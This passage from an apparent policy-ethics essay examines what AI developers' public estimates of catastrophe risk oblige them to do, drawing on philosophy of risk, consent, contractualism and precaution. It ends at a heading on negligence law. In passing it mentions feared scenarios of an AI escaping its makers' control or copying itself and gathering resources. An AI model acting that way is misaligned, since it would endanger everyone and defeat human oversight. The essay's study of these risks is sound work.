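# What an AI Developer's Own Stated Probability of Catastrophe Should Oblige It to Do

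## What AI developers have said about the chance of catastrophe

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of the people who lead these companies or work for them have said in public that AI could wreck human civilization or kill everyone, and several have put the chance at 10% or more. A stated probability is a figure that a developer, or someone who works for it, has publicly given for the chance of an AI catastrophe. The companies have meanwhile kept building more capable models. Which moral and legal duties follow from a stated probability depends a good deal on exactly what people have said.

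Researchers usually call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", but "doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The feared causes include people using a very capable AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and an AI escaping the control of the people who built it.

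### The public statements

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The statement includes no probability or date and doesn't commit anyone to any particular action.

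Altman has mostly spoken in similar terms. In September 2026 he told Axios that AI models were becoming superhuman in many respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters." Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself an optimist on a podcast in 2025 but described the underlying risk as "actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20%. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen."

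The statements reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, and thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He gave no probability, though he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

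Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), replied within about a day that Coxon was right. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

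Hubinger's sentence is unusually complete. It gives an event (everyone dies), a time horizon (ten years) and a clear sign that he was speaking for himself. Only a day or so later, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed Hubinger's percentage to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's deadline, which cut the horizon from ten years to about four.

Other numbers from people at the companies, or with close ties to them, are older and less precise. All are personal estimates. The table draws mostly on *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence.

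| Speaker | Number | Event | Time horizon and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI, if its makers do the job badly |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI and later Anthropic, 2023 | Between 10% and 90% | "p(doom)", with no definition | None |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
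| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | The same |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind, 2023 | About 20% | AI causes her own death | Before 2100 |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI systems wipe out humanity | No time limit |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | "p(doom)", with no definition | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | 10–25% | In dispute (see below) | None |
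| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | More than 10% | All humans die | Within ten years |

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the conditions, horizons and definitions behind these figures differ from speaker to speaker. The conditions are the easiest to overlook. Christiano's 20% applies only if somebody builds AI that can replace human labor, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of that happening. Someone who gives even odds that such AI will exist by 2035 would get 0.5 × 20%, or a 10% chance that AI built by then kills most people by 2045. Christiano made another conditional forecast when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, writing that he expected a permanent loss of control over superintelligence if its builders went ahead "without more robust alignment."

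### What Amodei's number refers to

Journalists and critics cite Amodei's figure more than any other, but in versions that do not match. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, published in Fortune, Nolan (2026) described it as a 10% to 25% probability "that AI destroys humanity". Axios had reported a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." Fortune's wording refers to extinction or something close to it, while Axios's could cover much more.

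The range seems to come from an October 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". Amodei spoke there of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. He included misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself, and gave no time frame.

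On September 17, 2025, at an Axios conference in Washington, Jim VandeHei asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, and then gave a figure of 25%, along with a "75% chance that things go really, really well." The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so they look more like a rough division of the possibilities into good and bad than an estimate of a defined event. Axios explained in its own words that p(doom) means the destruction of humanity, and other outlets gave their own explanations. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* listed threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. Windows Central connected the 25% with job losses.

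Dario Amodei most recently discussed his estimate in June 2026, in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The journalist Emily Chang said he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at 10–25%, and he accepted the description. When she remarked that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, he agreed that 25% was too high and said the goal was to make it much lower.

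The fairest reading is that Amodei has for about three years given a personal estimate of 10–25% for a civilization-scale disaster, up to and including extinction, with no end date. Fortune's wording is too narrow. A collapse that left a billion survivors would count toward Amodei's number but not Hubinger's, so the two are not independent estimates of the same event.

### Industry risk and own contribution

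Chang also asked whether something Anthropic had built might cause the collapse. Amodei said he hoped not. He attributed the probability to the technology itself and to the existence of many countries and companies. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still cannot promise that its planes will never crash. According to the published summary of the interview, he also thinks Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it.

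Two quantities are in play here. *Industry risk* is the chance that AI from any developer causes a catastrophe. *Own contribution* is the amount by which one developer's conduct changes that chance:

own contribution = (industry risk given what the developer does) − (industry risk if it acted differently)

All the numbers in the table are estimates of industry risk, or of something close to it. Own contribution can be much smaller, and it can be negative, as Amodei believes Anthropic's is. But it depends on which alternative "acted differently" refers to. Suppose that industry risk is 10% now, and that it would be 10.5% if Anthropic did not exist and 9.8% if Anthropic trained its models more slowly and with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's own contribution is then −0.5 percentage points compared with not existing, and +0.2 compared with taking the more careful approach. Amodei's claim could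 therefore be true and still leave open whether Anthropic should be doing something else.

No frontier developer appears to have published an estimate of its own contribution to the risk of catastrophe, and none appears to have adopted a figure for industry risk as its official position. Anthropic came closest in October 2026, when it warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without giving a percentage. The probabilities stated so far are therefore those of individuals. A company's moral responsibility for what its chief executive or head of alignment science believes may well differ from its legal responsibility.

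### How people arrive at the numbers

Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from AI by counting past cases, as an insurer can for plane crashes. People who state a probability are combining judgments about how soon AI will surpass humans, how hard it will be to control, and how governments and rival companies will behave, often without writing any of the steps down. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI and puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who produces such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess." He has also said that his own view is above 50%. Both figures can be sincere, because the lower one allows for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

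A single figure also hides what the speaker expects other people to do. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think nothing can prevent the disaster, another because they think people could prevent it but probably won't. The difference matters for a developer's duties, because there is little a developer could usefully do if the disaster can't be prevented.

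The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against relying on the numbers in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can support a probability with the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory of how the event comes about, or a record of good judgment. Extinction by AI has no close precedent and no such theory behind it, and a good record on elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events this rare. They conclude that governments should not restrict what people may do on the basis of guesses that look like measurements.

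Opinions on the chance of AI doom vary widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs his own company, considers it far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. Given that spread, a law that applied to a developer whose estimate was 10% but not to one whose estimate was 9% would be absurd.

It is less clear that the objection helps a developer. Not knowing the probability is no reason to think it low, and Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is alarming at either end. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about a state imposing one group's guesses on everybody else, but here the people who made the guess are the ones taking the risk. If a company's leaders sincerely believe there is a 10% chance of disaster, that number is evidence of what they foresee, even if it is a poor estimate of the actual risk.

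In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that much more significant government action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". That position is consistent with a 10–25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the estimate mostly reflects ignorance. But someone who knows so little about a danger that large has an obvious reason to investigate it and to let others check.

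### The charge of marketing

Other critics doubt that these statements are sincere. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk up an imaginary future harm to distract from present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models, but that none of them observed it. Within months European leaders were talking about extinction too, and the president of the European Commission later pushed for a weaker AI Act.

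Other critics suspect a financial motive. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, suggests that frightening investors is a way of telling them how powerful the product is. Many people read Hubinger's post this way because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A third group suspects that safety-minded companies want rules that would shut out their competitors. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei called the suggestion that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie".

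Amodei usually defends Anthropic by citing sacrifices it has made for caution. Asked at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 whether the company's mission was marketing, he pointed to the delayed release of the first Claude model. In the 2026 Bloomberg interview, he said that withholding Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, had hurt Anthropic commercially. These examples are only moderately persuasive, because they come from an interested party and a reputation for caution itself has market value.

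Warnings about AI are more credible when they come from people with less to gain from them. Coxon gave up his career in the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns of this kind by June 2025. Legg gave his estimate in 2011, when there was no chatbot to advertise. Kayser-Bril shows that talk of extinction has been useful to the industry, but it could still be sincere.

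If someone proved that a developer did not believe its own estimate, it would still have obligations, though different ones. A company that told the public and its investors there was a 10% chance of mass death, without believing it, would be accountable for misleading them.

### What outside experts expect

Concern at this level extends beyond the companies. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading academic AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This one had three rounds and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts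 rated the severity of those they knew about.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments continued their existing practices. Their estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

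These percentages resemble Hubinger's, but they refer to a far smaller event. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and a severe cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030 for much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, and one such tournament estimated the chance of extinction by AI this century at roughly 3%. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarize belief, that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, and that nobody should add the 18 risks together, because the catastrophes probably overlap.

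The study suggests that many specialists take seriously the possibility of a large AI disaster within a few years, but it does not confirm a 10% chance of extinction. Its evidence on who should act is more direct. For nearly every risk, the experts gave one of the two highest ratings for responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, and also to governments and regulators. They rated users and the wider public as the most exposed. If sensible precautions can cut a 21.5% risk to 12%, a good part of the danger depends on what people choose to do.

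### An example developer

No real company has published the figures needed for a calculation, so this example uses an invented developer. It states a 10% risk that the industry will cause a catastrophe within ten years, or slightly more than 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. It has assets of $500 billion. The catastrophe is the death of all 8 billion people, and at $1 million a life the loss is $8 quadrillion. The price per life is deliberately low (American regulators use more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules), and the total leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

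The loss is 16,000 times the company's assets. At a 10% probability, the expected loss from the whole industry is $800 trillion, or 1,600 times those assets. If the company itself adds a tenth of a percentage point to the probability, its share of the expected loss is $8 trillion, still 16 times its assets. For its share to be no larger than its assets, the company could add at most 0.00625 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000. These figures are only illustrative, and a company that lowers the risk on balance would have a negative share.

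Such a developer might owe any of four duties. A duty of disclosure would require it to tell regulators, investors and the public what it believes about the risk and on what evidence. A duty to accept liability would make it pay for the harm its AI causes, perhaps even if it had taken reasonable care. A duty to insure would require it to buy cover or set money aside in advance for harm it could not otherwise pay for. A duty to pause would require it to stop or slow developing more capable models, either on its own or once a stated condition is met, such as reaching a danger threshold or its rivals agreeing to stop too.

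## When believing that one's work is dangerous creates a moral duty

Each of these duties depends on an argument from what a developer believes to what it ought to do. A simple version has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The developer believes that AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. By continuing its work, it imposes some of that risk on people who have not consented to it.
3. It is wrong to impose such a risk without a sufficient justification.
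4. The developer must therefore stop, reduce the risk to a level it can justify, or justify itself to the people it exposes.

A company could accept the whole argument and still build AI, if its justification were good enough. Philosophers disagree mostly about what would count as good enough.

### The belief and the exposure

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% can have a duty to act on it, even though they think a catastrophe probably won't happen. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would normally say he knew it was unloaded, but if somebody then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could sensibly say no. People have to ignore remote possibilities in order to think at all, but the worse the consequences of being wrong, the more remote a possibility must be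 before they can ignore it. Nobody could reasonably treat a 10% chance of everyone's death as zero.

Premise 2 is harder to establish because the stated probabilities describe the risk from the whole industry, while the premise is about what one developer does. A developer can lower industry risk by taking the place of a more careless company, even if its own AI still has, say, a 2.5% chance of causing the catastrophe. If only total risk matters, the developer is protecting people. But if each person has a claim against being killed by others, it is still exposing everyone to a 2.5% chance of being killed by its AI. Displacing a worse company does not remove that exposure, though it may help justify it under premise 3.

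Few of the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is not agreeing to a risk of extinction, and people who never use the product face the same risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers whether developers need informed consent of the kind doctors obtain. Giving every person a veto would block any project that affects many people, but without one, some people will bear the risk against their will. He concludes that the companies need collective consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Even that would be incomplete, since American voters can't consent on behalf of Indian ones.

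A person can also have a duty to ask for consent without having to obtain it. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of someone who needs a neighbor's medicine to survive while the neighbor is away. The person may take it without asking, because asking would be too hard, but ought to ask if they easily can. A company can't consult eight billion people, but it can easily put the question to legislatures, and their answer is more useful if they know what the company knows.

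### Adding up the expected harm

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. A 10% chance that all 8 billion people die comes to 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths from all causes at the current rate of about 60 million a year. An optimist might accept that risk because, if AI ended disease and aging, it would save more than 800 million lives within 14 years.

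The answer changes if waiting is an option. Suppose that a delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, saving 400 million lives in expectation. Even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a six-year delay would save more lives than it lost. Anyone who also counts future people should be willing to wait far longer. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth if humanity avoids extinction.

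Hansson doubts that such arithmetic can settle what to do about a unique catastrophe. Averages are a good guide to seat-belt rules because there are many accidents, so a rule that lowers expected deaths from 400 to 300 a year will actually save about 100 people a year. Extinction happens at most once, so there are no repeated cases over which the outcomes could average out.

The arithmetic also leaves out who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman results in fewer expected deaths, 0.9 instead of 10, but a reasonable manager might refuse to send him. With AI, a few investors could collect most of the gains while everybody shared the danger, and the total would be the same as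 if the gains were spread evenly.

### Rights and compensation

Rights theories start from the person exposed to a risk. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates someone's rights. If imposing any risk is a violation, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. A probability threshold would solve that problem, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Nozick distrusted thresholds because a tradition that treats stealing a pin as a violation has no natural way to choose one.

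McCarthy accepts that people have a right against all risks of harm, however small, but denies that rights are absolute. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he holds that a person may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. He measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A drive in the country needs little justification, speeding needs a good deal more, and in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

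Thomson herself rejected a right against all risks, partly because it would turn trivial acts into infringements. Martin Smith (2024) raises a related objection in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. Making toast carries a minute risk of burning down a neighbor's home. Playing Russian roulette on the neighbor, with a revolver picked at random from an enormous set in which only one is loaded, can carry an equally small risk of death, yet only the roulette is plainly wrong. McCarthy explains the difference by the shooter's intentions. Smith replies that someone who played merely because a friend had promised him toast would be hardly any better.

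These puzzles are about tiny risks, and they matter much less when the chance of death is 10%. Hansson notes that most proposed limits for deadly risks lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and few exceed 1 in 10,000. If the example developer adds a tenth of a percentage point to industry risk, it exposes each person to an additional 1 in 1,000 chance of death, ten times the 1 in 10,000 limit.

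Spreading a risk over many people doesn't excuse it either. McCarthy imagines a man who could pay to dispose of a poisonous chemical safely but would rather save the money. He could dump it in a pond, which would give one neighbor a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which would give each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. McCarthy argues that if dumping the chemical in the pond is wrong, so is dumping it in the river, because the claims of all those people add up. A developer that could lower a risk by spending more on safety or moving more slowly is in a similar position.

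The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options and so reduces their control over their lives. Someone who lays hidden traps across a field takes away safe paths from everyone who walks there, including those who never step on a trap. An extinction risk from AI would do this to an unusual degree, because nobody could move away from it.

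Many rights theorists would allow some risks if the victims are compensated. Nozick accepted this for some acts, but not for those that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. He also thought that a society that bans a risky activity may owe compensation to people the ban disadvantages. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Even a smaller catastrophe could exceed a developer's ability to pay. A million deaths at $1 million each would cost $1 trillion, twice the example developer's assets. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could realistically repair. Applied strictly, her principle would forbid a great deal, including some dams and chemical plants. But it does show why a promise to pay for the damage can't justify a developer's conduct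 unless the money exists.

### When the people at risk also stand to gain

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. He sees three differences between the driver and a company about to release a powerful model. Nobody knows the probability in the company's case, vastly more is at stake, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three are reasons for the company to show more restraint.

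The comparison makes the company's choice look too easy, because five minutes is a trivial gain. A fairer version would add a passenger who will die without treatment at a hospital across the canal. The strongest case for proceeding is that AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill many of the people it endangers, and might protect humanity from other disasters. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who relies on the hope of protection from other disasters, would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, which he calls his "Faust parameter". That is a fifth of the example developer's 10%. Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

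Hansson has his own theory of when shared benefits are enough to justify exposing someone to risk. He begins with a person's right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when something overrides it. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't sufficient, because that would allow people to exploit her. But requiring every single risk to benefit her would stop nearly all traffic and industry. So he looks at the whole pattern of exchange, in which she and others put up with the risks of each other's driving. His final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He includes "equitable" to address a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

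AI development doesn't meet this standard. Most people impose no comparable risk on AI companies and aren't guaranteed a fair share of the gains. A developer could come closer by sharing the benefits widely and giving the public some control over the risk. Under Hansson's rule, it would also have to justify the risk to each person individually. It would have to explain to a farmer in Malawi why *she* should face this danger, and a forecast of world economic growth wouldn't be enough.

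T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has a similar requirement. On this view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints about a risky act before its outcome is known (*ex ante*) or afterward (*ex post*). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyzes one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Ex ante, the second vaccine is the better bet for every child. Ex post, about a thousand children will have died, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child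 with a paralyzed leg. Frick takes the ex ante view. Scanlon first took the ex post view but later changed his mind and credited Frick.

The ex ante view offers a developer its best philosophical defense. If death counts as 0 and a person's present life as 10, a 10% risk of death is a good bet for her whenever success would raise her life above 11.1. But the bet also has to beat the alternatives. Most young and healthy people would be better off waiting a few years for a safer AI, while those who will die in the meantime might prefer haste. Contractualists resolve such conflicts in favor of the strongest individual complaint, without adding complaints together. The complaint of a dying 20-year-old with a one-in-five chance of a cure from early AI could then outweigh the complaints of everyone else on Earth about an extra 5% risk of death. That implication seems to count more against contractualism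 than in favor of hurrying.

Ex ante contractualists usually also attach conditions. Rahul Kumar's example is air travel, which benefits passengers but will eventually injure someone on the ground when a part falls off a plane. He would allow it if airlines meet standards of due care and the victims can claim compensation. A developer whose product might kill everyone could not compensate its victims, so it has to take correspondingly greater care.

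The ex post view is normally stricter, because in a large population even a small risk is almost certain to harm somebody, but it could be lenient about extinction. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. A 10% chance that everyone dies fails this test, despite the 800 million expected deaths, because there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer designed the test for routine activities like air travel, and he allows that complaints may be discounted for improbability when a harm falls below the threshold.

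Steuwer's alternative, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount complaints for objective risk but not for uncertainty that comes only from people's ignorance. In one of Rüger's examples, a vaccine is certain to fail in a thousand children with a particular gene, and the clinic that tested for the gene has lost the results. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving, but the thousand with the gene are certain to die. A stated 10% probability of AI catastrophe may largely reflect ignorance of this kind. If current methods of controlling AI contain a fatal flaw that nobody has noticed, the objective risk is much higher than 10%, and the stated figure would be a poor justification to offer the people who would die.

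### When nobody knows the probability

All of these theories work best with a known probability, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. A precautionary principle is meant for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on treaties and European law, defines it as the principle that governments may, and often should, act against a danger to health or the environment that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but can't yet prove. The principle therefore concerns how much evidence is needed before acting, which is different from a general preference for caution. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect should ground the plane before it has proof, because a needless delay does much less harm than a crash.

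Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends responding to a possible catastrophe by choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only if four conditions hold: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, those outcomes are realistic, and the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option would provide. AI arguably meets the first three, but the fourth is in dispute because enthusiasts care a great deal about what AI could bring. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also objects to strong precautionary principles in general because inaction has its own risks. Stopping AI, for example, might leave people exposed to a pandemic that AI would have helped to contain.

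Both objections are strongest against a permanent ban. They are weaker against a delay, or against a rule that the developer must show that the risk is acceptably small before it proceeds. Häggström wants the developer to bear that burden of proof. Precaution also answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the forecasts are too unreliable to act on, since not knowing the odds is itself a good reason to avoid irreversible steps.

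Physicists on the Manhattan Project set a precedent for investigating first when they examined whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, but in their written report they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project tested its first bomb in July 1945 with some doubt remaining. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for more research. AI developers have more reason than the physicists did to wait for better evidence, because they lack the kind of well-tested theory that the physicists could calculate from.

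### What saying it in public adds

The argument already applies to a developer who privately believes that the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Stating that belief in public also removes the excuse of ignorance, because a chief executive who has discussed the danger in interviews can't later claim that he never thought of it. Häggström makes this point about Altman and Amodei, and rejects ignorance as an explanation of their conduct. Courts may also use such statements, which gives companies a motive to stay silent.

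A public statement also warns the people at risk, though the value of the warning depends on what they can do about it. A sign beside an open pit lets walkers go around. In Endörfer's version of the air-travel case, an Amish farmer who never flies loses an arm to falling debris, and a warning would hardly have helped him, since he lives and works under the flight path. Individuals are in the same position with AI, but governments can regulate it, so a warning is valuable mainly if it reaches them in a form they can use. A regulator can learn little about what to inspect from a percentage without reasons.

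The third effect is that other people may rely on what a developer says. A bare estimate, such as "there is a 10% chance of disaster", gives them little to rely on because it contains no promise. But developers often combine their warnings with assurances that they take the danger more seriously than others do. If legislators decide not to pass a law because they trust such an assurance, the company becomes obliged to live up to it, much as a swimmer who shouts "I'll get him" has to try once the other rescuers turn back.

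### Would a silent rival owe less?

A company that privately believes its work is dangerous has the same duties as one that says so publicly, because the argument from belief to duty does not depend on a public statement. Suppose two companies train similar models on similar evidence, but only one has published a risk estimate. If the other company's leaders privately agree that the risk is 10%, the argument applies to them in full. They have also withheld information from the people they endanger, which makes their position worse. If only public statements created duties, a company would take on obligations by being honest that it could avoid by staying silent. This leaves open whether a company could avoid the duties by believing nothing alarming.

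The harder case is a rival whose leaders sincerely think the risk is negligible. Derek Parfit distinguished belief-relative duties, which are what a person ought to do if her beliefs were true, from evidence-relative duties, which are what she ought to do given her evidence. A driver who is sure that his brakes work, although they have been grinding for a week, does nothing wrong relative to his beliefs. Relative to his evidence, he should have stopped at a garage, and this is the standard that matters to pedestrians. By the same standard, the confident rival has the same duties as the worried developer, because they have the same evidence.

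That evidence might support a figure well below 10%, such as the 3% from one forecasting tournament. But 3% of 8 billion is still 240 million expected deaths, so the rival would need a very good reason to treat the risk as negligible. It would also have to explain why it disagrees with well-informed people at other companies, since their public estimates are evidence too, even if weak. So when one developer publishes its estimate, competitors that have stayed silent ought to investigate more than they otherwise would.

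Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether the confident rival deserves *blame*. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know of the danger, but only because he had failed to read a medical journal that described it. Smith asks whether he is to blame for both the failure and the harm, or only for the failure. Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which requires that they earlier neglected their duty to find out, knowing that this was wrong. Since it is hard to be sure that anyone did this, Rosen thinks confident blame is rarely justified.

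Rosen's argument could excuse a founder who had honestly never come across a serious warning. It does much less to excuse an executive who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then declined to pay for research into the danger. Even when the argument excuses someone, it removes only the blame. The doctor still ought to have used less oxygen, and a hospital could rightly have stopped him.

A sincere belief that one's work is dangerous matters morally even when it goes beyond the evidence. A man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun at a stranger has acted very badly, even if all the evidence showed that it was a toy. Likewise, a developer that believes in a 10% risk of catastrophe and ignores it shows a disregard for other people's lives that a mistaken optimist does not. If its leaders suspect that their number is too high, they should examine it and publish their reasons for changing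 it. They shouldn't cite the number to get attention and then dismiss it as a guess when asked what they are doing about it.

### When a belief belongs to the company

Individuals state these probabilities, but the duties at issue would fall mainly on companies. Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011) why a group's belief can't simply be what most of its members believe. An imaginary board of three directors can illustrate their central problem.

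| Director | Will AI soon surpass people? | Would it then be beyond the company's control? | Is the company's work therefore dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for thinking the work dangerous, and a majority rejects the conclusion. To reach a coherent position, the board has to do more than count votes on each question. It could vote on the two reasons and accept what follows from them, but the company would then hold that its work is dangerous although most of its directors disagree. For List and Pettit, what a group believes depends on how it is organized to form judgments and act on them.

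On this account, a chief executive's belief becomes the company's when the company's procedures give him the authority to settle the matter, or when the company plans and spends as though the belief were true. Amodei's 10–25% remains a personal estimate by that test. The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" in Anthropic's share prospectus is closer to a corporate belief, because a company issues a prospectus in its own name. Hubinger's figure is further from being Anthropic's view, since he said he was speaking personally.

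His opinion still affects what Anthropic ought to do. The company employs him to judge how well it can align its models, so his conclusions are evidence the company has, whether or not it adopts them. The same number from someone in sales would be weak evidence. An evidence-relative duty therefore doesn't depend on the company having an official estimate. A board that never asks its head of alignment how large he thinks the risk is makes the same mistake as the doctor who didn't read the journal.

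Employees who hold such beliefs have duties of their own, limited by what they control. A researcher can't pause a company's training runs, but she can report what she knows to people who can, refuse to work on a particular project or, as Coxon did, resign and say why.

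## What negligence law requires of someone who foresees a harm

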